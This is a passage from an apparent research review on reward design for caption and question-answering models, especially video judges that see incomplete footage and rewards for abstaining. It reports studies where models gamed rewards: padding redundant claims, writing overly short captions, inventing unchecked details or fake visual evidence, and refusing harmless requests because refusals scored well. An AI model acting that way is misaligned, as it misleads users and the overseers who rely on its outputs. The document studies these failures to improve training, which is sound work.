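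The weights determine when a guess is worthwhile. If the reference mentions a detail, leaving it out costs 1.25 and getting it wrong costs 1.6. Guessing therefore has the lower expected penalty whenever the guess is more than 22% likely to be right, because 1 − 1.25/1.6 is 0.22. The researchers tried three sets of weights with the relative reward:

| Weight of an omission | Weight of a false detail | Guessing is worthwhile above | False details per caption | Missing facts per caption |
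|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1.25 | 1.6 | 22% | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 25% | 1.32 | 0.92 |

As the threshold rises, false details become rarer and omissions more common, as expected. But the results at the last two thresholds differ more than their three-point gap would suggest, so something else probably contributed.

A caption can also be so bland that the judge finds no differences to list. D is then zero, and a simple version of the reward would give the caption full marks because there are no errors to count. The researchers instead give such captions a fixed neutral reward. This removes the incentive to write bland captions only if detailed captions usually earn more than the neutral reward, because GRPO compares each caption with the others in its group. If the detailed captions in a group average 0.42 and the neutral reward is 0.5, training still favours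 the bland one.

The method would need changes for a judge that sees only part of a video. For each difference between two captions, the judge must decide that one is right, both are right or both are wrong. It has no option to say that its evidence is insufficient. That option is rarely needed when the judge sees a complete image, but a judge with only the frames from 41:00 and 41:20 would need it often.

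### What a hedge costs

The researchers also worried that the model would avoid errors by writing "possibly" or "A or B". They therefore multiply the reward by a penalty:

reward × exp(−0.1 × max(0, hedges − free hedges))

A program counts hedges by searching for fixed patterns, including "appears", "around", "hard to tell" and alternatives such as "red or blue". A caption can have one hedge for each full 90 words without penalty. In a 250-word caption with five hedges, two go unpenalized and the other three reduce the reward by 26%.

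As intended, the penalty reduced hedging, from 1.75% of the words in the captions to 0.89%, slightly below the free allowance of one in 90 (1.1%). The numbers of false details (1.60 without the penalty, 1.52 with it) and missing facts (0.76 and 0.80) hardly changed, so many of the hedges were apparently unnecessary. On a larger validation set, the model did slightly worse with the penalty. Its captions had 0.68 more errors than Gemini-3-Pro's, up from 0.52 more without it.

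However, the program that counts hedges does not use the image. The judge's instructions allow uncertainty when the image is unclear, but the formula penalizes every hedge beyond the number it allows. If a video showed the folder incident in poor light, an answering model that wrote "possibly" could lose about 10% of its reward for that word, while one that wrote "People move around an office" would lose nothing.

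### Claim-by-claim rewards for video

Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to video in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CuRe, splits each caption into small claims in ten categories, such as objects, actions and lighting. A large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, checks each claim against the video and marks it as supported, conflicting or uncertain. It then matches the supported claims to claims from a reference caption by Gemini-3.0-Pro.

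Precision is the average credit per claim. A supported claim that matches the reference gets full credit, a supported claim that the reference lacks gets half, and all other claims get none. If C is the number of claims in the caption, S the number supported and M the number matched:

precision = (M + 0.5 × (S − M)) / C

Recall measures how much of the reference the caption recovers. Supported extra details can raise it too, but only up to a cap. If R is the number of reference claims, the number of extras that count, X, is S − M or R − M, whichever is smaller:

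recall = (M + 0.5 × X) / (R + 0.5 × X)

Suppose a caption makes 12 claims, and the judge finds nine supported and matches six of those to a reference of ten. The three supported claims that are not in the reference get half credit each. If all the claims belong to one category, precision is 7.5/12, or 0.63, and recall is 7.5/11.5, or 0.65. With 50 of these extra claims instead of three, only four would count, and recall would rise to only 0.67. Without the cap, recall would reach 0.89, and Gao and colleagues found that a model could exploit an uncapped score by adding many correct but redundant details.

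The reward is 0.7 × precision + 0.3 × recall, which gives 0.63 in the example. A separate penalty of up to 0.2 applies when a caption makes more than 1.5 times as many claims as the reference.

Empty captions get a precision of zero, since otherwise a model could avoid every error by writing nothing. But this rule excludes only the most extreme case. A caption with a single claim that is supported and matched has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so it scores 0.73, which is higher than the score of the caption with nine supported claims.

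The trained model did not end up writing one-line captions, probably because it hardly ever produced them during training. Gao and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on 78,144 detailed captions. They also penalized it for moving too far from that starting point, and stopped after 125 training steps.

### More precise, but not clearly vaguer

Gao and colleagues trained more copies of the same fine-tuned checkpoint with other rewards. They tested these copies on DREAM-1K, which compares the events in a caption with those in a human description. They also used VCapsBench, in which a text model answers questions about the video from the caption. Its coverage rate is the share of questions that the caption addresses.

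| Model or reward | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | VCapsBench coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.35 | 38.32 | 71.49 |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | 31.37 | 38.75 | 77.51 |
| One overall score | 36.53 | 38.35 | 77.27 |
| Precision and recall without half credit | 42.03 | 35.99 | 78.03 |
| CuRe precision only | 43.09 | 34.59 | 77.76 |
| CuRe recall only | 36.35 | 39.93 | 78.48 |
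| Full CuRe | 48.21 | 36.26 | 78.60 |

Full CuRe's precision was almost 15 points higher than the original model's, and its recall was about two points lower. Its precision was almost 17 points higher than the fine-tuned checkpoint's, and its recall was two and a half points lower.

The lower recall suggests that the captions are more selective, but other results suggest they are not vague. Coverage on VCapsBench was slightly higher than the checkpoint's. When a language model answered questions from the VideoMME benchmark using only the captions, it got 65.4% right with CuRe's captions and 52.0% with the original model's. That difference includes the benefit of fine-tuning, so it is not all due to the reward.

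One example of greater precision comes from a cartoon clip with a sack. The original model wrote that water sprayed out and drenched SpongeBob, which the video does not show. The CuRe model described the sack on the floor, a startled reaction near it and someone reaching towards it. This description is less dramatic but still fairly specific, and it replaces an invented cause with things a viewer could see.

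Surprisingly, using the overall score as the reward lowered recall by only 0.4 points and coverage by 0.2. A holistic reward caused clear shortening in *ClaimDiff-RL* but almost none here. The two studies used different models and data, and neither study explains the difference. Gao and colleagues ran each version only once, so gaps of a point or less may be chance.

### Where missing frames could enter CuRe

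CuRe's precision uses the strict default, because its judge is instructed to choose "uncertain" when in doubt and that verdict earns no credit.

On an hour-long recording, this would favour generic statements. CuRe's judge receives at most 128 frames, so the chance that any of them shows the three-second folder incident is 11%. Even if the reference mentions the incident, a true claim that the woman takes the folder scores 0.11 on average, while "people are moving around an office" scores at least 0.5.

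Generic claims get half credit, whereas under plain precision they would get 1. The judge is also instructed in the matching prompt to give low confidence to a claim that omits distinguishing details, so "a person moves" is unlikely to match "a woman takes the blue folder". But half credit is still more than the 0.11 that the specific claim gets, so the scoring still favors the generic one.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the judge may have seen less of the footage than the answering model. Both models sampled two frames per second, but the listed settings cap the answering model at 256 frames and the judge at 128, so the judge would have had fewer frames for any video longer than 64 seconds. However, a note in the paper describes the frames as identical. The caps didn't change between runs, so the results can't show what effect they had.

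### Very short captions from too much precision

The clearest case of a video model learning to write too little comes from a judge that never sees video. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaVid-R1*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model, also known as VidBridge-R1, to answer questions and write captions. For captions, GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted the events from the model's text and compared them with those in a reference caption. The main part of the reward was:

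reward = recall + α × precision

When α was 1, which weighted precision equally with recall, the model produced extremely concise captions. If the reference has ten events, a caption that describes ten events and gets five right scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, while one that describes only two events the model is sure of scores 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2. With α at 0.5, the longer caption scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose 0.5 for this reason.

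They also tested the rewards on VidCapBench, which has a judge answer questions from the caption alone:

| Caption reward | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | DREAM-1K F1 | VidCapBench accuracy | VidCapBench coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 48.6 | 29.9 | 37.0 | 10.3 | 76.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 35.6 | 30.6 | 32.9 | 12.2 | 80.4 |
| α = 0.5, with keyword reward | 40.4 | 30.6 | 34.8 | 13.0 | 80.8 |

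F1 combines precision and recall, and the very short captions had the highest F1 of the three. Their recall fell by less than a point. The loss of information showed up only on VidCapBench, where accuracy and coverage were lower. By itself, CuRe's high DREAM-1K score would therefore be weak evidence that its captions are good. Its results on VCapsBench and VideoMME are stronger evidence, because a caption that omits the relevant detail does badly on them.

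The weight on precision cannot be the whole explanation, because CuRe gives precision more than twice the weight of recall and did not produce such short captions. Fine-tuning on detailed captions, the penalty for moving away from the starting model and the half credit may each have helped CuRe avoid them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used none of these in their main method, but nobody has tested which matters.

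Their keyword reward also penalizes hedging much more harshly than *ClaimDiff-RL* does. A caption with no speculative words gains up to 0.4 for words that mark the order of events, such as "then" and "finally". A single "possibly" removes that bonus and subtracts another 0.2. The total loss of up to 0.6 can exceed the roughly 0.5 that a caption with average DREAM-1K scores would receive for its events.

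Adding the keyword reward raised precision by almost five points and left recall unchanged. The reward both favors words that indicate order and penalizes speculative ones, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The reward also gives no credit for "possibly", even when the footage justifies it.

### Rewards that encourage more claims

Some rewards push in the opposite direction. In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a reward for image captions that measures only completeness. A judge reads the caption without seeing the image and tries to answer a set of questions about the image, and the reward increases with each correct answer. Late in training, the reward kept rising while the captions became markedly less accurate.

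Tang and colleagues attribute this to details that none of the questions covered. The model could invent such details without lowering its reward. A video judge that accepts claims about unseen moments by default would have a similar effect. To catch invented details, Tang and colleagues add a second reward that splits the caption into claims and checks each one against the image.

*VersaVid-R1* also includes a task that directly rewards claims about unseen footage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues replaced one event in each video with a black screen and asked the model to work out what had happened. A text judge with the correct description gave 2 points for a fully correct answer, 1 for a partly correct answer without errors and 0 for an answer with errors. Training raised the model's score on 100 test videos from 80 to 114 out of a possible 200.

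Under this scoring, a specific guess is better than a safe partial answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be fully right. The task is legitimate, because the prompt asks for an inference and people had removed videos whose events they couldn't guess themselves. The study shows that a model can learn to be more specific about footage it never saw if the judge has the answer. It does not test whether this carries over to ordinary captions, where the reader expects a report of what is visible.

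### Errors that people find hard to detect

Training can also leave errors that are specific but hard to notice. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built ITHV, a dataset of 2,728 questions and other tasks about images. They asked 65 volunteers to check claims against the images, with five people per claim and a 20-second limit. They called false claims "obvious" if at least four of the five people judged them correctly, and "elusive" if most people got them wrong or the claims took longer to check. For example, describing a cloudy sky as clear is an obvious error, and describing a boat as wooden when its material is hard to see is an elusive one.

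Researchers trained three models with DAPO, a method related to GRPO, using a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. For one of them, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, ten people looked at sentences with errors from the model's image descriptions, 100 from the original version and 100 from the trained one. They detected 70% of the original model's errors but only 60% of the trained model's.

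Training cut the model's error rate from 47% to 19% on obvious items and from 67% to 43% on elusive ones. Because obvious errors fell proportionally more, a larger share of the remaining errors would be hard to spot even if the model had not learned to hide its mistakes.

Pang and colleagues also trained a version called DAPO-V, which penalizes a wrong answer more when people found the claim hard to check. The penalty is proportional to 1 − a, where a is the share of volunteers who judged the claim correctly. The penalty's overall strength rises when the weighted error rate is above a set limit and falls when the rate is below it. The researchers had to drop the usual division by the spread of rewards within each group because it would have cancelled these weights.

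With DAPO-V, the error rate on the elusive items fell from 43% to 35%. People detected 77.2% of the errors in the model's descriptions, more than for the original model, even though the ratio of elusive to obvious errors was still higher than before training. This ratio therefore can't fully explain the detection rates. With ten people and 100 sentences per model, chance may explain part of the difference.

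These results suggest that training does not always make models vague. "The boat is wooden" is a definite claim, though it is difficult to check. But the training reward came from a comparison with known answers, so the study does not show how a model responds to a judge that lacks evidence. It also does not report whether the descriptions became shorter or more general.

### Refusals and invented evidence

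A model can also learn to give no answer. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward depended only on the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A better reward also checked for keywords from the correct answer, and a third added a keyword check for visual evidence. Qwen3-VL-235B then judged which responses exploited the reward instead of doing the task.

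| Reward, smallest model | Exploited the reward, clear cases | Exploited the reward, ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| Answer keywords | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Answer and evidence keywords | 27.7% | 36.7% |

Under the first reward, models refused harmless requests because refusals scored well. This shows that a model can drift towards uninformative answers when the reward directly favours them. However, these refusals concerned safety, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would admit that it lacks footage.

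The evidence check instead let models earn the bonus by naming visual details without examining the image properly. Its keyword search could confirm that a response mentioned a detail but not that the detail was in the image. In tests with charts, a response could give the right answer and support it with invented evidence. Yao and colleagues report that using a vision-language model to check the meaning of the evidence reduced the problem. A video judge would need the relevant frames to do the same.

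To see whether training caused these failures, Yao and colleagues looked at cases where the reward was higher than before reinforcement learning. In several settings, exploitation was more common in those cases than overall. Larger models did better but still had the problem. With the structure-only reward, the 32-billion-parameter model exploited the reward in 18.3% of clear cases, and 54.9% of its responses were worse than before. Adding answer keywords lowered these figures to 11.9% and 26.4%.

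The training method also affected how often models exploited a flawed reward. In a stress test, one exact refusal phrase earned 5 points and every other answer lost 1. Models trained with GRPO exploited this reward in 48–53% of cases, and those trained with another method, RLOO, in 67–68%. Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rate to its normalization, which limits the influence of one very large reward. When the gaps between rewards are small, normalization increases their influence instead.

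### Which reward led to which change

| Reward | What the judge or scoring rule used | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score (*ClaimDiff-RL*) | The whole image, with or without a reference caption | Shorter captions, fewer false details, more omissions |
| Claim differences, relative (*ClaimDiff-RL*) | The whole image and a reference caption | Long captions with few omissions |
| Claim precision and recall (Gao and colleagues) | Up to 128 frames and a reference caption | Much higher precision, slightly lower recall |
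| Event precision equal to recall (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) | A reference caption | Extremely short captions |
| Completeness only (Tang and colleagues) | Questions about the image | More false details |
| Correct answers only (Pang and colleagues) | Known answers | Fewer errors, but harder for people to detect |
| Structure only (Yao and colleagues) | The form of the response | Refusals of harmless requests |

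In most of these cases, models changed in whichever way the reward penalized least. Captions became shorter when omissions were lightly penalized or hard to notice, and less accurate when extra claims carried no penalty. Vagueness is therefore one possible result of a flawed reward, and missing footage is at most one cause of vagueness.

### The experiment that would test missing footage

None of these six papers compares training runs that differ only in how many frames the judge receives, so they do not test whether missing footage causes vague answers.

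The closest experiment varied how many frames the answering model saw, not the judge. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained their model on 16 frames per video and tested it on up to 128. On DREAM-1K, recall rose from 32.8 to 36.7 and precision from 37.9 to 39.3. An answering model that sees more frames can report more events correctly, but the experiment does not show what the model would learn from a judge that sees fewer frames than it does.

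CuRe would be a convenient starting point for the missing test. A developer could keep the answering model at 256 frames and train copies with a judge that receives 16, 64 or 256, with everything else unchanged. The test videos should contain both brief events and things that stay on screen for a long time. If missing footage makes answers vague, claims about brief events should become rarer as the judge receives fewer frames, while claims about things that stay on screen should change much less. If both became rarer by the same amount at every frame count, the cause would more likely be the general bias towards short captions that *ClaimDiff-RL* found with complete images.

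Researchers could repeat the same runs with half credit for "uncertain" claims. If the theory of default credit is right, the model should keep more of its true claims about brief events but also invent more claims about them. Telling the true claims from the invented ones would require checking them against the full video. One CuRe training run takes about 2,000 GPU-hours, so six would take about 12,000, not counting repeats to rule out chance.

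## Models that decline to answer: measurements and training

An answering model that lacks the frames needed to answer a question can decline to answer instead of guessing or giving a generic answer. Measuring how often models do this requires knowing which questions can't be answered from a given set of frames. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had people determine this separately for each frame budget in *VirtueBench*.

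The benchmark has 1,328 questions about 901 videos. The questions come from six long-video benchmarks, with the multiple-choice ones made open-ended, and exclude any that Gemini-2.5-Flash could answer from one random frame or general knowledge. Each video was sampled at 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 frames, as far as its length allowed. For each set of frames, one annotator wrote down the answer it supported, or "The video does not provide enough information" if it supported none, and a second annotator checked the work. A question can therefore have up to five correct answers.

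One question asks how many points a basketball team had when its opponents first scored. In the 64-frame version, the scoreboard reads 3–0 in one frame and 10–5 the next time it appears, so the correct response is that the frames don't show the answer. The 512-frame version shows the score going from 7–0 to 7–2, so the correct answer is 7. With 64 frames, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B declined to answer, while the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B inferred an answer of 3.

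The published accuracy figures imply that 38% of the questions cannot be answered from 64 frames, 22% from 256 and 15% from 1,024. Only the longer videos have versions with the most frames, so these percentages come from different sets of videos.

### Which models refuse

Yu and colleagues tested 25 models and told them not to guess. GPT-4o graded the responses from their text. When the frames did not answer a question, it accepted only a refusal. It was told to ignore words such as "possibly", so it counted a hedged guess as a guess.

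These are the results of eight of the models with 64 frames:

| Model | Declined when the frames lacked the answer | Correct when the frames contained it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.2% | 30.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 45.7% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.2% | 45.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 58.0% | 59.5% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.5% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5-chat | 19.8% | 61.7% | 45.6% |
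| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.6% | 44.7% | 27.8% |
| Keye-VL-8B | 0.2% | 39.7% | 24.6% |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the highest refusal accuracy at any frame count, 84.8% with 128 frames. Several model families almost never declined, even though the prompt told them to. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may behave differently.

A model can refuse often and still be unreliable. A program that declined every question would score 38.4% overall with 64 frames, which is better than 14 of the 25 models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right on only 30.1% of the questions that could be answered from its frames, compared with 38.0% for the much smaller LLaVA-Video-7B. Some of its failures were probably needless refusals, though Yu and colleagues don't report how many. They show one needless refusal by Qwen3-VL-32B, which declined a question about the Gucci family tree even though its 1,024 frames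 showed the whole tree.

Gemini-2.5-Flash declined less often as it received more frames, and its refusal accuracy fell from 58% with 64 frames to 23% with 1,024. More frames may make a gap in the footage harder to notice, but the change in videos could also explain some of the drop. GPT-4o's refusal accuracy rose from 71% with 64 frames to 79% with 256.

Refusals also depended heavily on the prompt. Yu and colleagues found that removing the instruction not to guess cut refusal accuracy by nearly half for most models that had shown some ability to refuse. Their published comparison covers only Qwen3-VL models, and accuracy fell most in the versions that reason before answering. A developer who wants abstentions during training should therefore ask for them in the prompt, or the answering model may rarely produce one for the judge to reward.

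### Lucky guesses on ordinary benchmarks

Most long-video benchmarks compare every response with an answer based on the full video. A model that received 64 frames and correctly reports that they don't show the event gets no credit, while one that guesses may get full credit.

The supplement to *VirtueBench* shows how much this can affect rankings. With 64 frames per video, scores on the multiple-choice version of MLVU, an older benchmark, were 75.8% for InternVideo2.5-8B, 71.2% for LLaVA-Video-7B and 56.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On VirtueBench the order was reversed, with scores of 22.7%, 23.6% and 38.0% respectively.

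Yu and colleagues think honest refusals probably explain Qwen2.5-VL-7B's low score on MLVU, the older benchmark. Refusals are likely part of the reason, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 53% of the questions that could not be answered from its frames, while LLaVA-Video-7B declined 0.4%. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B also scored about ten points lower than LLaVA-Video-7B on questions that could be answered from its frames, so it would probably have trailed on MLVU even if refusals had not been penalized.

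VirtueBench counts a correct answer as an error when the frames don't support it, which is debatable. In the Gucci example, GPT-5 answered correctly with 64 frames, but probably from general knowledge, so the benchmark marked it wrong. The rule makes sense for testing whether a model reports what it saw, but a user who only wants the answer might prefer the guess.

### When answering pays

Whether a guess is worthwhile depends on how the grader scores errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a grader that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". They prove that abstaining is never the best response under this rule, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this rule.

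They also point out that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when the model knows only that the date is in autumn. If the answer key has an exact date, "sometime in autumn" gets no credit. Right-or-wrong grading therefore pushes a model towards specific guesses, whereas a judge without the footage may encourage vague answers.

A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and an error −k, and the model is right with probability p. Its expected score for answering is:

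p − k(1 − p)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for abstaining, when the model's confidence p is greater than k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% when k = 1 and 75% when k = 3.

If an answering model is 60% confident that a woman in a red coat took the folder, naming her has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 when k = 1, so it should answer. When k = 3, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and it should abstain.

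Kalai and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold t, setting the penalty for errors to t/(1 − t) and stating both in the prompt. (They print a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) Their follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested a version of this on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt offered partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as an error penalty. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but with penalties equivalent to 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. Stating the rule in the prompt is not enough if a model overestimates how often it is right.

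These thresholds assume that the only alternative to answering is abstaining. If the model can also give a generic answer that always scores v, a specific answer has a higher expected score only when its probability of being correct is above (v + k)/(1 + k). With v = 0.3, as in the earlier default-credit example, the threshold rises from 50% to 65% when k = 1, and from 75% to 82.5% when k = 3. Below the threshold, the model's best option is a generic answer, such as "people move around an office", because it scores 0.3 and abstaining scores 0. Rewarding abstention reduces vagueness only if abstaining scores higher than a generic answer.

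### Teaching video models to refuse

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?*, trained video models to recognize unanswerable questions. They took accurate descriptions of videos and changed an object, relation or attribute in each. GPT-4 then wrote a question based on the false description and explained why it can't be answered from the video. A question might ask for the breed of a cat in a video with no cat. Models that could correctly report that there was no cat would still name a breed when asked for one.

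The researchers trained three models on 30,000 unanswerable questions and 30,000 answerable ones, using either direct preference optimization (DPO) or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the correct responses. The test had 300 questions of each kind. Before training, the models almost never declined to answer the unanswerable questions.

| Model | Training | Unanswerable questions it now declines | Answerable questions it used to get right but now declines |
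|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | Fine-tuning | 66% | 50% |
| Video-LLaVA | DPO | 59% | 14% |
| VideoChat2 | Fine-tuning | 85% | 25% |
| VideoChat2 | DPO | 71% | 9% |
| VLM-RLAIF | Fine-tuning | 67% | 10% |
| VLM-RLAIF | DPO | 64% | 8% |

The last column measures how often training made a model refuse answerable questions it had previously got right. Fine-tuned Video-LLaVA refused half of these, or roughly 70 of the 300 answerable questions. Its overall accuracy does not reflect this loss, because it rose from 24% to 47% as the model learned to decline the unanswerable half of the test. DPO caused fewer needless refusals than fine-tuning in all three models, but also fewer correct ones.

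When Yoon and colleagues prompted the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-Video to state when a question was unanswerable, it declined only 7% of the unanswerable questions it had previously tried to answer. Training models to decline transferred only partly to new material. On 100 questions that people wrote about videos from another source, the trained models declined 40% to 45% of the unanswerable questions they had previously attempted.

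The questions in this study ask about things that are absent from the video, so the correct response to the cat question is that there is no cat. The question about who took the folder does have an answer, but the frames miss it. A model trained to say that absent things are absent might see only sparse frames, none showing anyone take the folder, and wrongly claim that nobody took it. The accurate response would be that the available footage does not show who took the folder. Yoon and colleagues did not test whether their training leads to this mistake.

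### Rewards for abstention in text models

The most detailed experiments on rewarding abstention use text. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with GRPO on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. A correct answer earned +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which corresponds to k = 1. A language model decided whether each answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer.

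For Llama-3.1-8B, with retrieved documents to help it answer, the results on CRAG were:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| +1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| +1 if correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The reward that treated abstentions as errors produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. Giving abstention its own score halved wrong answers and lowered correct ones by fewer than four points. On hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with this separate score declined to answer 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while some of the other models got nearly all of them wrong.

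The trade-off was worse on MuSiQue, a harder benchmark that the models had not trained on. Switching from the two-score reward to the three-score reward reduced wrong answers from 73.7% to 15.9%, but it also reduced correct answers from 26.1% to 15.0%. So a model can lose many correct answers even when its training judge has a reference answer for every question.

Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, an abstention worth a makes answering worthwhile above a confidence of (1 + a)/2. The last column applies a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer to their results:

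| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct minus wrong | Correct minus 3 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining gives the best balance, but their main measure, correct answers minus wrong ones, uses the same weights as that reward. If a wrong answer counts three times as much as a correct one, the positive reward does best. The right reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which the experiment can't determine.

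Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, describe a method by Wu and colleagues that lets the user make this choice. The user sets a risk level t, and the model scores 2t − 1 for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above t.

TIAR adjusts the credit for abstention to the difficulty of each question. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses, of which two are correct, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The mean reward is −0.25, and each abstention gets an advantage of about +0.30. TIAR then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that were correct. Here p̂ is 2/6, so the advantage rises to about +0.63. If four responses had been correct and two wrong, the advantage would have started at about −0.30 and fallen to about −0.63.

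TIAR's measured benefit over TruthRL's reward is small. Pan and colleagues compared the two on 31 sets of questions, using a score that combines how many unanswerable questions a model declines with how often its refusals are justified. TIAR scored higher on 17 of the 31, and average accuracy was almost the same (72.6% against 72.7%). They ran each method only once, so TIAR's lead could easily be due to chance.

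### When the judge does not have the answer

Each of these text rewards requires the judge to know whether an attempted answer was correct. Wei, Yang and colleagues and Pan and colleagues had reference answers to check against. The same approach should work for short questions about video that come with an answer key, and the judge would not need to see the footage. But this approach would still reward a lucky guess as much as an observation, since the key doesn't show what the answering model saw.

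An open-ended description of an hour-long recording has no complete answer key, so the judge has to rely on its own frames.

In one experiment, Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based checker and trained again. The resulting model gave wrong answers to only 3.6% of questions, but its correct-minus-wrong score was −3.6, so it got almost nothing right and must have declined about 96% of the questions. The rules probably rejected correct answers whose wording differed from the reference, so attempting an answer usually lost a point, while abstaining lost none.

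A video judge with a strict default could have the same effect. Suppose an abstention earns 0 in the earlier model of default credit. At 15% coverage, the confidence above which a specific claim pays is:

| Default credit u | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| −1 (strict) | Never |
| −0.1 | 78% |
| 0 (neutral) | 50% |
| 0.1 | 22% |
| 1 (permissive) | Always |

Under the strict default, even a model that watched the woman take the folder and is certain of it averages 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70. Abstaining scores higher until the judge's coverage reaches 50%. Under the permissive default, even a fabrication scores higher than an abstention, so the model has no reason to abstain. At 15% coverage, any default u below about −0.18 makes abstention the best response to every question, and any u above about 0.18 makes it the worst. At 1.3% coverage, these limits are only about 0.013 from zero, so even a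 small change in u can make abstention the best or worst response.

TIAR would make a strict judge's error worse. If four sampled answers truthfully describe the woman, four others are abstentions, and the judge's frames don't show the incident, the judge marks all four descriptions wrong. The share of correct attempts, p̂, is then zero, so TIAR treats the question as impossibly hard and raises the advantage of each abstention from +1 to +2, even though the model was right every time it attempted an answer.

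The neutral default avoids this problem because an undetermined claim earns the same reward as an abstention. The threshold for answering stays at 50% at any coverage, provided that true and false claims are equally likely to be checked. When the frames miss the moment, all eight responses in a GRPO group score zero and the model learns nothing from them. The neutral default works only if the judge recognizes that its frames are insufficient. It also doesn't remove the advantage of generic answers, which at 15% coverage still earn more than either an abstention or a claim that is 90% likely to be true.

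Some rewards also give positive credit for abstaining when a question is unanswerable. Yoon and colleagues could do this because they had written the questions to be unanswerable. Wei, Yang and colleagues instead sampled 256 answers to each question before training and treated the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct. Adding this credit to the three-score reward lowered the correct-minus-wrong score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. Wei, Yang and colleagues suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned. In video, such labels could go out of date faster, because a model that searches the timeline may load different frames on each attempt.

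A judge that decided answerability from its own frames would cause a more serious problem. VirtueBench bases its labels on the frames that the answering model received, and gives 1 point for a correct answer when those frames contain it and 1 point for a refusal when they don't. Suppose a developer used the same rule as a training reward but took the labels from a judge whose frames showed the incident in only 15% of cases. A model that always declined would average 0.85. A model that saw every incident and described each one correctly would average 0.15, because the judge would treat the other 85% of its answers as guesses.

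A developer could avoid relying on the judge by deliberately removing footage that the answering model needs. VirtueBench's annotators recorded when the evidence for each answer appears. Using questions with this information, the developer could remove the relevant frames from the model's input in half of the training examples and reward abstention. The other half would keep those frames, and the developer would reward the correct answer. People would need to check that the remaining frames didn't give the answer away. Neither Yoon and colleagues nor the text studies trained a model with evidence deliberately removed in this way.

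## Judges that abstain, weigh their uncertainty or look again

Training an answering model to abstain leaves the judge with the same footage. A developer can also change the judge to withhold a verdict when its frames don't settle a claim, give uncertain verdicts less weight, or fetch the frames it lacks. All of these changes depend on the judge detecting that it lacks footage it needs, and the common measures of uncertainty often reflect other things.

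### What a judge's uncertainty measures

The easiest measure of uncertainty to get is already in the judge's output. In a survey of how judges produce scores, *SoliReward* (2025) describes a common method that takes the score from the probability the model gives to the word "yes". A judge asked whether its frames support the red-coat claim might give "yes" a probability of 0.5. This could mean that one frame shows a blurred figure who may or may not be a woman, or that the frames show only a bare desk. If the judge were instructed to reject unsupported claims, it might give 0.05 in the second case. That score could be misread as confidence that the claim is false, although the frames don't settle the matter.

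Some judges estimate a spread as well as a score. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), which judges edited images, treats each score as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If two such scores are independent, the first is higher with probability:

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

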